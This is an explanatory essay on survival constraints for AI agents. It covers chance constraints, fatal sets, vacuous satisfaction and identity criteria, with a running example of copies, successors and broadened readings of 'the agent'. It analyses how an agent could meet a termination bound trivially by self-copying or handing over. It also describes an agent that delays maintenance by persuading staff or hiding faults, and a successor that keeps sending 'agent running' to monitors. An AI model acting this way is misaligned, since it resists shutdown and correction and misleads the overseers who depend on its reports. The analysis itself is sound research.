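# How copies, successors and redefined identity can satisfy a limit on an AI agent's own termination

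## What a survival constraint says and what it takes as given

A survival constraint requires the probability of an AI agent's termination to stay below a stated bound. A designer might impose one on a system that runs a long experiment or looks after infrastructure, where a shutdown partway through would cause serious problems. Engineers have had the mathematics for such limits for decades, but software, unlike most machinery, can run in many places at once and can continue, perhaps in altered form, after any particular machine has stopped. An agent might therefore meet the bound by copying itself, by setting up a successor, or by taking "the agent" to mean something that hardly ever ends. Whether any of this counts as survival depends partly on the constraint's formula, which is better understood, and partly on what the word "agent" refers to.

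### Agents, policies and error states

In the standard model, the world is in some state at each moment. The agent observes the state and takes an action, and the action, together with chance, determines the next state. A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action in each situation, or the probability of each possible action. Because chance affects what happens, one policy can lead to many different histories, some more likely than others. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, the aim is usually to find a policy with the highest expected total reward.

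The fatal set, written F, is the set of states that count as the agent's termination. Its closest relative in the engineering literature is the set of "error states" in the work of Geibel and Wysotzki (2005), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints*. These are undesirable or dangerous states, and the agent's control of the process ends when it enters one. The risk of a policy π from a starting state x is the probability that the history ever reaches such a state:

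$$\rho^{\pi}(x) = P(X_t \in F \text{ for some } t \mid X_0 = x)$$

Here X_t is the state at time t, and ∈ means "is in". The designer sets a threshold and looks for the most rewarding policy whose risk does not exceed it. Geibel and Wysotzki argue that attaching a large penalty to the error states instead would discourage errors without showing how probable they remain. They also think that when a chemical plant may explode and kill people, it is wrong to measure the explosion on the same scale as the plant's yield.

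The main test case is a feed tank upstream of a distillation column, which separates two substances. Liquid flows into the tank at randomly varying rates. The controller sets the outflow at each of 16 time steps and tries to keep it near 0.8 in the model's units. A run fails if it ever reaches an error state, in which the tank level is outside 0.25 to 0.75, the concentration of the first substance is outside 0.1 to 0.4, or that of the second is outside 0.6 to 0.9.

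The choice of threshold affects how well the controller performs and whether any policy qualifies. In a simpler version that tracks only the level, the learned controller's squared deviation from the ideal outflow averaged 0.02 when it had to stay within the limits with probability 0.9, and under 0.008 when the required probability was 0.8. In the full version, the lowest risk any learned policy reached was 0.062, so a designer who required a risk of at most 5% would have had no policy to choose from.

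### Four ways to write the limit

*A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) describes seven common ways to formulate a safety constraint, some of which limit the expected amount of harm and others its probability. Those that limit probability are the relevant ones for termination.

A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of failure in each period separately:

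$$P(X_{t+1} \in F \mid X_0, \dots, X_t \notin F) \le \delta \quad \text{for every } t$$

The constraint requires that, given that the agent has survived so far, the chance that the next step ends it is at most δ. Control engineers often leave out the condition of survival so far and bound the probability of being in an unsafe state at each time step, which suits a tank whose level can go out of range and come back. Termination is usually understood to happen only once, so the natural quantity to bound is the conditional probability, which medical statisticians call the hazard. *Reinforcement Learning For Survival, A Clinically Motivated Method For Critically Ill Patients* (2022) applies the hazard to intensive care, as the chance that a patient who is still alive dies within the next time step. Along any one course of treatment, multiplying the chances of surviving each step gives the chance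 of surviving the stay.

A whole-run chance constraint puts a single limit on the entire period up to some final time T:

$$P(X_t \in F \text{ for some } t \le T) \le \Delta$$

This is Geibel and Wysotzki's risk, measured over a run with a fixed end. The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances, so a designer can guarantee a limit on the whole run by dividing it among the steps. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, note that this method is too cautious for long runs. They also explain that per-step limits are popular for systems with no end date because, under mild assumptions, the probability of staying safe throughout an infinite run is zero, so a whole-run limit can't be met.

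Their analysis also shows that the best policy under a whole-run limit has to remember one bit, which records whether the run has already failed. After a failure, there is nothing left for the constraint to protect, so the policy pursues performance alone. This hardly matters if the agent is gone. But if the designer's F covers only the loss of the original system, and something else keeps running afterwards, the constraint places no limit on it.

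An almost-sure constraint sets the permitted probability to exactly zero:

$$P(X_t \in F \text{ for some } t) = 0$$

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints*, study a more general version, in which each step does either one unit of damage or none, and the total must stay within a fixed budget with probability one. A budget of zero, which they call the harshest case, gives the formula above. Any chance of termination then breaks the constraint, whether it is one in a billion or one in two. In the level-only version of the tank problem, Geibel and Wysotzki estimated that their safest controller kept within the limits with probability 1.0. But the inflows follow a bell curve, so an inflow of any size has some tiny probability. The true risk is therefore slightly above zero, and no controller satisfies the almost-sure constraint.

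Some states outside F are already lost. Early in a run the tank's inflow averages 1.8 while the outflow cannot exceed 1.05, and the level rises by about 0.075 per step even at full outflow. A tank at 0.70 is within its limits, and one step later it will almost certainly be above the ceiling of 0.75. Viability theory, a branch of mathematics concerned with systems that must stay inside given bounds, deals with this by way of the viability kernel. As Massiani, von Rohr and colleagues (2025), in *Viability of Future Actions*, define it, the kernel is the set of starting states from which some policy avoids the failure states at all times with probability one:

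$$\mathrm{Viab}(F) = \{x : \text{for some } \pi,\ P(X_t \notin F \text{ for all } t \mid X_0 = x) = 1\}$$

An almost-sure constraint has a solution only if the agent starts inside the kernel. *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a softer kernel, which contains the states from which some policy can avoid failure states for a finite number of steps with probability at least 1 − δ. A state is therefore in this kernel exactly when some policy starting there meets a chance constraint on the whole run.

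### The fatal set is an input

Each of these formulas includes F, but none includes a test of whether F is the right set. Wachi and colleagues include the unsafe set in what they call the "constraint tuple", which the designer supplies, together with the threshold, before optimisation begins. Schmid and colleagues start from a "predefined set of safe states". Castellano and colleagues write the damage indicator into the problem statement, next to the states and rewards. Geibel and Wysotzki are open about this in a small demonstration on a six-by-six board, where they made the squares along two edges error states, as if low coordinates were dangerous. The algorithm would have run in the same way if they had picked the other two edges, and would have avoided those instead.

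The theorems hold for any choice of F. Removing a state from F never raises the probability of entering F during the run, so any policy that met a whole-run or almost-sure constraint before the change still meets it afterwards, and the viability kernel cannot shrink. If F is empty, every policy satisfies every version of the constraint and every state is viable.

None of this is a problem for the tank, because its limits are physical and two engineers who disagreed about whether the level was 0.74 or 0.76 could check the gauge. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (García and Fernández, 2012) widens the idea of an error state to include damage or injury to the agent itself, which brings it closer to termination. Its test cases are parking a car, balancing a pole, hovering a helicopter and managing a simulated company. A crashed helicopter is easy to recognise.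 Bankruptcy is defined by convention, but people agreed on the definition and wrote it down well before anyone trained an agent to avoid it. In the intensive-care work, there is one patient, and the hospital records whether that patient dies.

Suppose that an operator stops an AI agent's process on one server while another process, with the same trained model, keeps running on a second. Even a complete description of the world would not settle whether the resulting state belongs in F. It does if "the agent" means the process on the first server, but not if it means the trained model wherever it runs. The computed risk for the same policy and the same physical events could therefore be close to one under the first definition and close to zero under the second. Someone has to choose a definition before the risk can be computed and compared with the bound.

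### When survival is the objective

In the cases so far, survival has been a constraint on some other task. A few researchers make it the whole objective, and the difficulty then comes from a single word.

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, gives the agent a binary "alive flag" A_t, which is 1 if the agent is alive at time t and 0 if it is dead. The objective is the probability that the flag never drops:

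$$\max_{\pi} P(A_0 = 1, A_1 = 1, \dots, A_{T+1} = 1 \mid \pi)$$

To make this learnable, Yoshida sets the reward at each step equal to the logarithm of the chance of being alive at the next step. Logarithms turn products into sums, so the rewards along one history add up to the logarithm of the chance of surviving it. Raising the average reward therefore raises a lower bound on the logarithm of the overall chance of survival.

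What sets the flag to 1? The idea comes from models of animals. An animal counts as alive while bodily variables such as energy and water stay within a "viability zone", and Yoshida softens the edge of the zone into a probability, which the agent is assumed to know. In the experiment the animal is a battery-powered agent on a three-by-three grid. Its battery runs from 0 to 100 and loses one point per step, and eating the right object restores five. If E is the battery level, the chance of being alive at the next step is

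$$\exp\left(-\frac{(E-60)^2}{1000}\right)$$

and half that if the agent has eaten the wrong object. By this formula an agent with a full battery has about a 20% chance of lasting one more step, which is worse than its chance with the battery at 30. No fact about batteries makes it so. Yoshida needed some definition of being alive in order to test the method, and wrote one down. Yoshida (2018), in *Homeostatic Agent for General Environment*, later took the same objective into richer settings, some of them with visual input.

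A more recent definition comes from Altman (2026), in *Detecting Intrinsic and Instrumental Self-Preservation in Autonomous Agents*, who wants to tell agents that pursue their own continuation for its own sake from agents for which it is only a means to reward. An agent of the first sort, on Altman's definition, maximises

$$E\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{1}[\text{alive}_t]\right]$$

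The indicator is 1 while the agent is alive and 0 otherwise, and the factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later moments less weight. The experiments use a ten-by-ten grid with a goal cell and a shutdown trap, and each step's record includes the agent's position, its reward and an alive flag. The flag's meaning is obvious when there is only one agent on the grid. But if there is an identical agent in the far corner when the first one falls into the trap, the definition doesn't determine whether the sum stops at that point.

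The two objectives also treat interruptions differently. Suppose an operator switches the agent off for an hour and then restores it from a backup. Altman's sum loses an hour's worth of ones and then resumes, while under Yoshida's objective the first zero makes the whole run count as a failure. This difference arises only if the flag reads 0 during that hour. Someone who thinks a stored backup is enough to keep the agent alive would leave the flag at 1, and the interruption would then affect neither objective.

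According to *Matters of Life and Death in Computational Cell Biology* (McShaffrey, Agmon and Beer, 2025), a simulation of living cells needs an explicit death condition before it can show which cells survive, and modellers tend to write these conditions ad hoc, with little consistency between models.

### Instances, copies, successors and identity criteria

Stating the open question for a software agent requires four terms. An instance is one running process, with its current memory, on particular hardware. For example, a text editor open on a laptop with an unsaved paragraph is an instance. Closing it without saving destroys the paragraph, but the program remains on the disk.

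A copy is another instance with the same program, the same parameters (the numbers that training has set in a model) and, where stated, the same memory. Opening that editor on a second laptop gives a copy without the memory. Cloning a virtual machine (a simulated computer that runs inside a real one) can copy the memory too, including the unsaved paragraph.

A successor is a different system that the agent builds, trains or arranges to carry on after it. A payroll program whose last job is to export its records and start its replacement has a successor, even if the two programs share no code.

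An identity criterion is a rule for deciding which later systems count as the same agent, and therefore when the agent has ended. Websites use different rules to identify their visitors. A site that identifies visitors by a cookie, a small file stored in the browser, counts anyone who deletes it as a new visitor. If the site uses a username and password instead, it can identify the same person on any machine.

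For a software agent that can copy itself, F is undefined until someone supplies a criterion for which systems count as the agent. F is then the set of states in which no such system remains. An agent under a survival constraint can therefore make copies or prepare a successor so that more systems meet the criterion, or it can use a broader criterion. Either change may lower the computed risk without making the event the designer had in mind any less likely.

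## Three ways to meet the constraint without preventing the termination it was written for

Suppose a company sets an AI agent to run an experiment that lasts ten periods, on a server with a 0.1 chance of stopping the agent's process in each period. Power cuts, hardware faults and maintenance all contribute, and what happens in one period has no effect on the next. The company requires the agent to keep the probability of its own termination at or below 0.05 over the whole run. The process has about a 0.35 chance of lasting all ten periods, so if the agent does nothing its risk is

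$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

which is thirteen times what the company allows. Finishing early wouldn't help, because even a single period at 0.1 breaks the bound. To protect the process itself, the agent would have to cut the chance of a stop to about 0.005 per period, perhaps by arranging backup power and asking the maintenance staff to wait. But it might also meet the bound while leaving the process as fragile as before.

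### Copying, handing over and reading "the agent" more broadly

Suppose the agent starts a second instance at the start of the run, with the same program, parameters and memory, on another equally unreliable server. The original process still has a 0.65 chance of stopping during the run, but if the servers fail independently, the chance that both processes stop is about 0.65 × 0.65, or 0.42. Further copies could bring this below 0.05. The number needed depends on whether the agent can replace lost copies and whether one event can destroy them all. Copies lower the risk only if the fatal set consists of the states in which no copy is running. If the company's definition refers to the original process, the risk stays at 0.65 however many copies the agent makes.

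An agent can also meet the constraint by handing its work to a successor and shutting itself down. Suppose it builds a new system to run the experiment, puts it on a server with a 0.005 chance of failure per period, and makes the switch before the first period. The successor's chance of stopping during the run is 1 − 0.995^10, or about 0.049, which is just inside the bound. The policy therefore passes if the criterion counts successors as the agent, assuming that the successor sticks to the task, which successors don't always do. But if the criterion refers to the original process, the risk is exactly 1, because the plan includes shutting that process down, which is the event the company wanted to prevent.

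Under a broader reading, "the agent" means the trained parameters, wherever they are stored, and the agent can meet the constraint without doing anything. It ends only when no record of the parameters remains. Suppose they are also in a file on a backup disk, and the chance of losing the file is 0.001 per period. Over ten periods, the risk of termination is at most 1 − 0.999^10, or about 0.01, so the constraint holds even though the process is as likely to stop as before.

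The company might have written this broad definition itself, without thinking about backups. Or it might have given the agent an instruction about "your own termination" and left the agent to work out what "your" covers. *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models* (Hao and Ho, 2026) lists five possible answers, in which "I" refers to the model's weights, its running process, its family of models, its goal or its preferences. Each has its own condition for ending.

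Copying starts a second process on the servers, and handing over leaves a different system running there. These changes lower the computed risk of termination only if the identity criterion already counts copies or successors as the agent. A broader reading of identity changes the criterion but nothing on the servers. An agent can also make a copy and then adopt a criterion under which the copy counts.

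The same ambiguity arises in a theorem about exploration in Cohen, Catt and Hutter's *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020). The theorem covers reinforcement learners that explore enough to eventually act optimally in any computable environment. Unless the true environment offers near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability one any given event either happens to such an agent or moves permanently out of its reach. The event they mainly have in mind is the agent's destruction, which could be defined simply as all future rewards being zero. But suppose, they write, that the agent has arranged for a copy on another machine to continue its operations after the original stops receiving observations and rewards. On some theories of personal identity, this agent still exists.

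Cohen and his co-authors can leave the definition open because their theorem holds for every event. A company that wants to enforce a bound has to choose a definition. In a footnote, Cohen's group shows that a formal definition is possible in principle, using the set of all histories for which a particular person, asked whether the agent seems to have been destroyed, would answer yes with probability above 0.9. That set is exact, but which histories it includes depends on what that person thinks about copies.

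### Why a smaller fatal set never raises the risk

A broader identity criterion removes states from the fatal set, which can never raise the risk over a whole run. The proof is short. A history is the complete sequence of states in one run. Let E_A be the set of histories that count as the agent's end under criterion A, and E_B the set that count under criterion B. Suppose that every history in E_B is also in E_A. Then E_A consists of E_B together with the histories that only A counts, and these two parts don't overlap. For any policy π, therefore,

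$$P^{\pi}(E_A) = P^{\pi}(E_B) + P^{\pi}(E_A \setminus E_B) \ge P^{\pi}(E_B)$$

where E_A \ E_B means the histories that only A counts. Their probability can't be negative, so the risk under B is never greater than the risk under A.

The same point follows, without set notation, from how Geibel and Wysotzki compute risk. They assign 1 to any run that reaches an error state and 0 to any other run, so the expected value equals the risk. Every run that gets a 1 under B also gets a 1 under A, so B's risk can't be higher than A's.

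The gap between the two risks is the probability of the histories that are fatal only under A. With one copy in the running example, the gap is 0.65 − 0.42 = 0.23, the chance that the original process stops while its copy keeps running. If B's fatal set is empty, the gap equals A's entire risk, and even a policy of switching off every server in the first period meets the constraint.

An agent that looks for the most rewarding permitted policy may therefore have more policies to choose from under B, and it is free to pick one that is far riskier by A's standard. The handover was an example, since it raised the original process's chance of stopping from 0.65 to 1.

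The proof covers limits on the whole run but not per-step limits on the hazard, the chance of ending in the next period given survival so far. Suppose an operator stops a process with probability 0.05 in the first period and, if it is still running, with probability 0.05 in the second. In the third period, the operator deletes the parameters of any process that has stopped. If the agent is the process, the hazards are 0.05, 0.05 and 0, which meets a per-step limit of 0.05. If the agent is its parameters, the hazards are 0, 0 and 0.0975, which exceeds that limit. The whole-run risk is 0.0975 either way, but the broader reading, in which the agent is its parameters, moves all of it to the third period.

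### Which criteria contain which

The result applies only when one set of endings contains the other. For three of the criteria it does. When every copy has ended, this instance has ended too, because it is one of them. When the whole lineage has ended, meaning the agent, its copies and all their successors, then every copy has ended. Hence

$$E_{\text{lineage}} \subseteq E_{\text{copies}} \subseteq E_{\text{instance}}$$

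where ⊆ means "is contained in". For any policy, the risk is highest if only this instance counts, lower or equal if any copy counts, and lower or equal again if any member of the lineage counts. This depends on the lineage really including all the copies. If the company kept a register of approved successors and treated only those as the lineage, an unregistered copy could outlive it, and the order would break down.

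The trained parameters fit into this order only if they stay fixed. A running copy holds its parameters in memory, so if no record of them exists anywhere, no copy with those parameters is running. But an agent that keeps learning during the experiment changes its parameters, so the old set could disappear in the third period while the process runs until the tenth.

On Hao and Ho's definition, an agent that is identical with its goal ends when no system pursues that goal. This can happen before or after the agent's lineage ends, so neither ending implies the other. A successor might drop its predecessor's goal, or an unrelated system built by another company might pursue it after the last member of the lineage has gone. The goal can even end while this instance is still running, because an operator can give the process a new objective.

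Switching to a goal criterion can therefore raise the risk of termination as well as lower it. If the company plans to give the agent a different experiment in the sixth period, and nobody else is working on the old one, the agent is certain to end under a goal criterion, even if its process never stops. An agent that sought only the lowest calculated risk would not always choose the criterion that sounds most generous.

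### Vacuous satisfaction in formal verification

In model checking, a program examines a model of a hardware or software system and reports whether a specification is true of it. Engineers say a specification holds vacuously when it is true for an uninteresting reason. For example, a specification might require that an acknowledgment eventually follows every request. Gurfinkel and Chechik (2010) explain in *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* that a system in which no request ever occurs satisfies this requirement vacuously. They cite Beer and colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa, who found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design. In that team's experience, these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the modelled environment.

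Such passes are easy to miss. Kupferman and Vardi observe in *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* that a model checker can support a negative answer with a counterexample, but most tools offer nothing comparable for a positive one. Beer and colleagues look for a part of the specification that makes no difference to the result. If the system still passes when "acknowledgment" is replaced with something impossible, there were no requests. Purandare and Somenzi, in *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that hold and would still hold if made stronger.

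Lowering the bound from 0.05 to zero is the simplest way to strengthen a survival constraint, but it has no effect if the fatal set is empty, because every policy then satisfies the constraint vacuously. The same is true if the set has members that no policy could ever reach.

The fatal set, meaning the states that count as the agent's termination, can be empty without looking empty. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026), a paper on translating mathematics into a form that computers can check, includes a similar case. A formal statement about the zeros of the Fresnel integrals passed as faithful to the original when it was translated back into ordinary language, but its assumptions contradicted one another, so it applied to nothing. A company could make the same mistake by writing that the agent has terminated once its process has stopped and that same process is reporting that it has stopped. This definition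 sounds careful, but no state can satisfy it because a stopped process can't report anything.

Copying is different, because all the copies can still fail. An agent that has brought the risk down to 0.04 by making copies would violate the constraint if the company lowered the bound to 0.03, so the bound still matters. The same is true of reading "the agent" as its parameters, which left a small risk that they would be lost. A vacuity check would therefore find nothing wrong with either, but both count as trivial satisfaction if the company wanted to keep the original process running. To expose them, someone would have to enlarge the fatal set to include the end of the original process, which would return the risk to 0.65. But this test is useful only to someone who has already decided that the original process is what matters.

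In the example of requests and acknowledgments, the environment controls the requests, and the system passes by luck when none arrive. An agent searching for a rewarding policy might bring about the empty case itself. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) study automated checks on work done by AI agents, and call a check vacuous if it passes when the work is missing. One of their own checks required that the debits in a ledger equal the credits and that every transaction have a category, so an agent could pass it by deleting all the transactions. They found 47 vacuous checks in their catalogue, in code that had already passed review and shipped.

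Another of their checks resembles a change of identity criterion more closely. It was meant to catch invented legal citations, and it recognised citations by the law report abbreviations listed in a reference file. It passed an invented case from a series of reports that wasn't in the file, because it never recognised the case as a citation. Similarly, if a criterion identifies the agent with its goal, the end of the process doesn't count as a termination, so the constraint never applies to it.

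Bhardwaj and colleagues distinguish vacuity from what they call self-attestation, in which the party being checked supplies the value that the check relies on. The term fits a broad reading of the agent's identity well if the agent chooses that reading. Suppose the company monitors the agent through a regular message that says "agent running", and a successor keeps sending the message after the original has gone. Requiring the message to exist wouldn't help, because the successor still sends it. Their remedy is to use a value that the party being checked doesn't control, such as the server's own record of the original process. If the company chose the broad definition and monitors it independently, there is no self-attestation, though the constraint may still fail to protect the original process.

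Researchers in formal verification disagree somewhat about what vacuity is. Gurfinkel and Chechik want a robust definition, because under the original one, adding new labels to a model could turn a vacuous pass into a non-vacuous one. They can treat this as a defect because the extra labels are irrelevant to how the system behaves. People disagree, however, about whether it matters that the original process has gone when an identical one is running elsewhere.

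### Has the agent evaded the constraint or met it?

So far the company has wanted to keep its original process running. If it only wanted the experiment finished, copying would be a good solution. One extra copy would reduce the chance of an unfinished experiment from 0.65 to 0.42, and more copies could reduce it further. Whether copying is an evasion can therefore depend on what the company wants.

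The purpose of the constraint doesn't fully settle whether copying satisfies it, though, because the constraint refers to the agent's termination and not to the experiment. Some people hold that an agent survives as long as a copy of it does. If they are right, copying makes termination less likely, and a company that feels cheated specified the wrong constraint. Others think an agent is one particular process, so a copy, however similar, is a second agent and leaves the first agent's risk of termination unchanged.

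Researchers who work on the possible moral status of AI systems have not agreed on what counts as a single AI either. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) describes proposals that identify an AI with an instance, a model or a persona, which is the character a model takes on. The paper proposes that two systems may have the same functional self and still be separate candidates for moral concern, a distinction that the word "survival" obscures. On this view, the end of one system could matter morally even though the self it shared with the other continues.

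Lawyers also want to know what counts as one AI agent, so that they can assign liability. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) imagine a household assistant that starts seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection. Someone then discovers that AI agents have gained unauthorised access to a defence contractor's network. They ask whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen. A legal penalty deters an agent only if it falls on the agent that did the harm, so they want to draw boundaries around stable entities with coherent goals. That may be a sensible rule for liability, but it was not designed to show whether an agent has survived.

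## The view that only the running instance counts

The narrowest identity criterion counts only one instance as the agent. In the running example, this is the process on the company's first server. Suppose the agent starts three copies on equally unreliable servers before the first period. The chance that all four processes stop during the run is then about 0.18, and the chance that the original stops while at least one copy keeps going is about 0.47. Both outcomes count as termination on this view, so the risk is

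$$0.18 + 0.47 = 0.65$$

With ten copies the two parts are about 0.01 and 0.64, and the total hasn't moved.

The best argument for this view is that the agent can lower its computed risk only by making the original process less likely to stop. A copy could still help by keeping the original's server running, for example by switching on a generator during a power cut, which is what the company wanted. Handing over to a successor doesn't lower the risk, because it makes the original's termination certain. The company can also check the server's log to see whether the process stopped, and nobody has to decide how closely a copy must resemble the original.

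### Rovers, spacecraft and duplicates

People already talk about valuable machines in roughly this way. When NASA gave up trying to contact the Mars rover Spirit in 2011, its twin, Opportunity, was still active. JPL managed both rovers, and its announcement, *NASA's Spirit Rover Completes Mission on Mars*, describes a change to "a single-rover operation". Opportunity's continued operation didn't mean that Spirit had survived. The parallel with copying is imperfect because Opportunity had its own history and no copy of Spirit's memory.

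The intuition is stronger for people. Someone about to die would probably take little comfort from hearing that a perfect duplicate had just woken up in another city. But philosophers are divided over related cases. In the 2020 survey reported in PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 40% accepted or leaned towards the view that a teletransporter that rebuilds a person from new matter kills that person, and 35% thought the person survives. When the brain is replaced by a digital emulation, 54% thought the person dies and 27% thought the person survives. The instance view implies death in both cases. More philosophers chose that answer than survival each time, but it had a majority only in the emulation case. Both questions were also about humans, who have never had backups, rather than AI agents.

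### Long runs

Over a long enough run, the instance is almost certain to end. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, consider an individual with a fixed chance μ of disappearing in each period. The chance that it has gone by period T is

$$1 - (1-\mu)^T$$

which approaches 1 as T grows, however small μ is. If the risk per period were one in ten thousand, fifty times lower than the 0.005 that a ten-period run allows, the instance could run for 512 periods before breaking the bound of 0.05.

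The result assumes that the risk doesn't keep falling. If the risk in period t were 0.03/t², the risks over all periods would sum to slightly less than 0.05, and a single instance could meet the bound with no end date. But the risk would have to fall to three in a million by period 100 and keep falling after that. Sandberg and Armstrong doubt that any finite set of precautions could achieve this, because some random events would always get past them. Their solution is to keep adding copies, which doesn't help someone who thinks that only the original counts.

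A company that holds the instance view can set an end date or fall back on a per-step limit on the chance of termination. However, an instance whose chance of ending was exactly at a limit of 0.005 in each step would have about a 99% chance of ending within a thousand steps.

### Maintenance becomes fatal

The 0.1 chance of a stop in each period includes maintenance. Suppose that planned restarts account for 0.06 of it, power cuts for 0.03 and hardware faults for 0.01. Even if the agent could prevent every power cut and hardware fault, the restarts alone would give a risk of

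$$1 - 0.94^{10} \approx 0.46$$

No policy that leaves the maintenance schedule alone comes close to meeting the bound of 0.05. An agent that obeys the constraint therefore has to interfere with maintenance, perhaps by persuading the staff to postpone it or by hiding the faults that would prompt a restart. Searching for policies that satisfy the constraint is enough to lead the agent to do this, even if it doesn't fear death.

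Fisher argues in *Is your robot afraid of dying (and why you should care)?* that some self-preservation is useful, partly because a robot without it would not go for repairs. Under the instance criterion, self-preservation can instead lead a robot to avoid repairs that involve a restart, because the restart ends the agent. Fisher asks why an AI would fear being turned off if it were confident of being booted up again. His proposed rules for weighing decisions place a high value on the AI's mind and only a modest value on its body, so an agent with a good backup has little reason to resist losing its hardware.

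Engineers' usage is less favourable to the instance view with the Mars rover Curiosity than it was with Spirit. In February 2013, Curiosity's team deliberately switched it to its second onboard computer because of a memory problem on the first. JPL's *Computer Swap on Curiosity Rover* (2013) describes this as a step towards restoring routine operations, and the rover is still called Curiosity. Engineers use the name for the vehicle, whichever computer it runs on. If they had used it for the process running on the first computer, the switch would have ended Curiosity.

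People don't treat every interruption as an ending. NASA last heard from the Mars orbiter MAVEN in December 2025, when a fragment of its signal showed that it had gone into safe mode, a state of minimal activity. NASA did not end the mission until June 2026, after a review board concluded that the spacecraft's batteries had drained and it could not be recovered.

### Listing the permitted interruptions

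A defender of the instance view can reply that the designer should list the interruptions that don't count. In the running example, each exception lowers the computed risk.

| Interruptions that the company permits | Chance per period of a stop that still counts | Risk over ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| Maintenance restarts | 0.04 | 0.34 |
| Maintenance restarts and restarts after power cuts | 0.01 | 0.10 |
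| All of these, and moves to a new machine after hardware faults | 0 | 0 |

The server is equally unreliable in every row. Each exception may be sensible, but the company can't write it down without saying what makes the process after the interruption the same agent as the process before it.

If the agent restarts with all its memory, most people would probably accept that it is the same agent. But it might restart from a backup made three periods ago, or with the right program and no memory of the experiment. A rule that only says restarts are permitted doesn't distinguish between these cases, so the company also needs to specify how much must be restored.

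Moves to a new machine are harder, because the instance criterion originally referred to particular hardware. Once the company drops that requirement, it has to identify the agent by something that can be moved, such as its program and memory, and copies have these too. If the new process may start before the old one stops, an agent that copies itself to a second server can describe this as an early migration, and the exception for hardware faults then allows the copying that the criterion was meant to rule out.

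Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, try to write such rules for long-running agents. They ask, "If the model is replaced, did the agent migrate or die?" and answer that it can migrate. They define the agent by its identity record, its memory and its versioned code, and treat the language model, the machine and the chat account as replaceable. In one trial an agent moved from a laptop to a desktop and back, then switched from an OpenAI model to an Anthropic one, and later changed chat services. Its identity record, its memory and the identifiers of 22 past tasks were unchanged afterwards. By their definition this was one agent throughout, although on the strict instance view it ended with the first move.

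Zhao and Zhao also address the copying problem. Two copies of an agent's files on two servers contain the same name and memories, so these can't be used to tell which copy is the true continuation. They therefore allow at most one running system to hold the authority to continue, and the old system must give up that authority before anyone captures its state for the move. A copy that the agent made without permission would not count. This is probably the best way to allow maintenance while keeping most of the instance view's strictness.

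But people grant the authority, so under this rule the agent is whichever system the company allows to carry on. If the original server fails and the company authorises a copy to take over, the agent has survived. The rule also depends on cooperation. Zhao and Zhao say their guarantees do not cover a detached copy with its own working credentials. They also say their definition is not a complete theory of identity.

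The company could try to avoid these problems by borrowing the test from MAVEN and counting a stop as fatal only if nobody can reverse it. That would exempt maintenance without a list, but it would make the fatal set hard to monitor. After the Spirit rover fell silent in March 2010, NASA kept trying to reach it into 2011 in case stronger spring sunlight revived it, and nobody knew in the meantime whether it was in a fatal state. The company would also still have to decide what must come back, since the agent may not have recovered if its server restarts with a different program.

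### What continues when a Quine agent renews itself

Someone who refused every exception and accepted the consequences for maintenance would still have to say what "this instance" is. *Quine* (Ke, 2026) describes a system that runs each agent as an ordinary operating-system process and identifies it by its process number. A language model makes the agent's decisions, and it can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. When a long task fills the context, the agent can save brief notes on its progress and use a standard operating-system call, exec, to start again with an empty context.

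The Linux Programmer's Manual page *execve(2)* warns against describing an execve call as executing a new process, because "there is no new process" and an existing one begins to run a new program. In Quine, only some parts of the agent continue through the call.

| Part of the agent | What happens at the call |
|---|---|
| Process number and parent process | Continue |
| Open files, including the place reached in the input | Continue, unless marked to close |
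| Notes saved in the process's environment variables | Continue |
| Instructions for the task | Continue by default, but the agent can change them |
| Program | Starts afresh by default, but a different program can replace it |
| Working memory and the conversation so far | End |
| Other threads of execution, timers and memory locks | End |
| Files on disk | Unaffected |
| Language model | Unaffected, since it runs remotely and stores nothing between requests |

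Ke calls running out of context "cognitive death" and the end of the process "physical death". In one set of trials, agents had to find a particular passage in a long record of conversations, such as the sixth short essay about distance. The agent renewed itself nine times on a record of 178,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) and about twelve times on one of 279,000. The notes it passed on could be as brief as the number of essays found, its rough position in the record and some partial text. Quine succeeded on all three long records, while a model given each record in one piece failed on all three.

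The agent with the shorter of these records survived its task if the instance is only the process, but it ended nine times if the instance also includes the process's current memory. Under the first definition, the computed risk of termination is therefore only the chance that the process stops. Under the second, it is 1 for any task that is certain to need a renewal.

Both readings have drawbacks. An agent that had to preserve its working memory could not renew itself, and would probably fail on long records. An agent that had to preserve only its process could use the same call to hand its process number to a program that does nothing but wait for the tenth period to end. The server's log would show a single process that never stopped, but the company would have no experiment. The agent would have satisfied the limit trivially, without a copy or a second machine. Orseau's slot-centred agent,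 which identifies with a place where agents run, raises a similar worry, since something else could occupy that place.

Adding the program to the criterion would rule out that trick, but not the loss of memory. It also wouldn't cover the language model, which makes the decisions but isn't part of the process. Ke's design allows a different model to take over between requests while the process keeps running.

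Large data centres make "this instance" even harder to identify. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, distinguish a physical instance (particular hardware running a model) from a virtual instance (the model as it runs in one conversation, on whatever hardware). In an example they take from the philosopher David Chalmers, servers in New York, Texas and California process successive parts of one conversation. A single chip can also work on many conversations at once. Shutting down the New York server after its turn would end a physical instance, but the virtual instance would continue as long as the other servers kept the conversation going.

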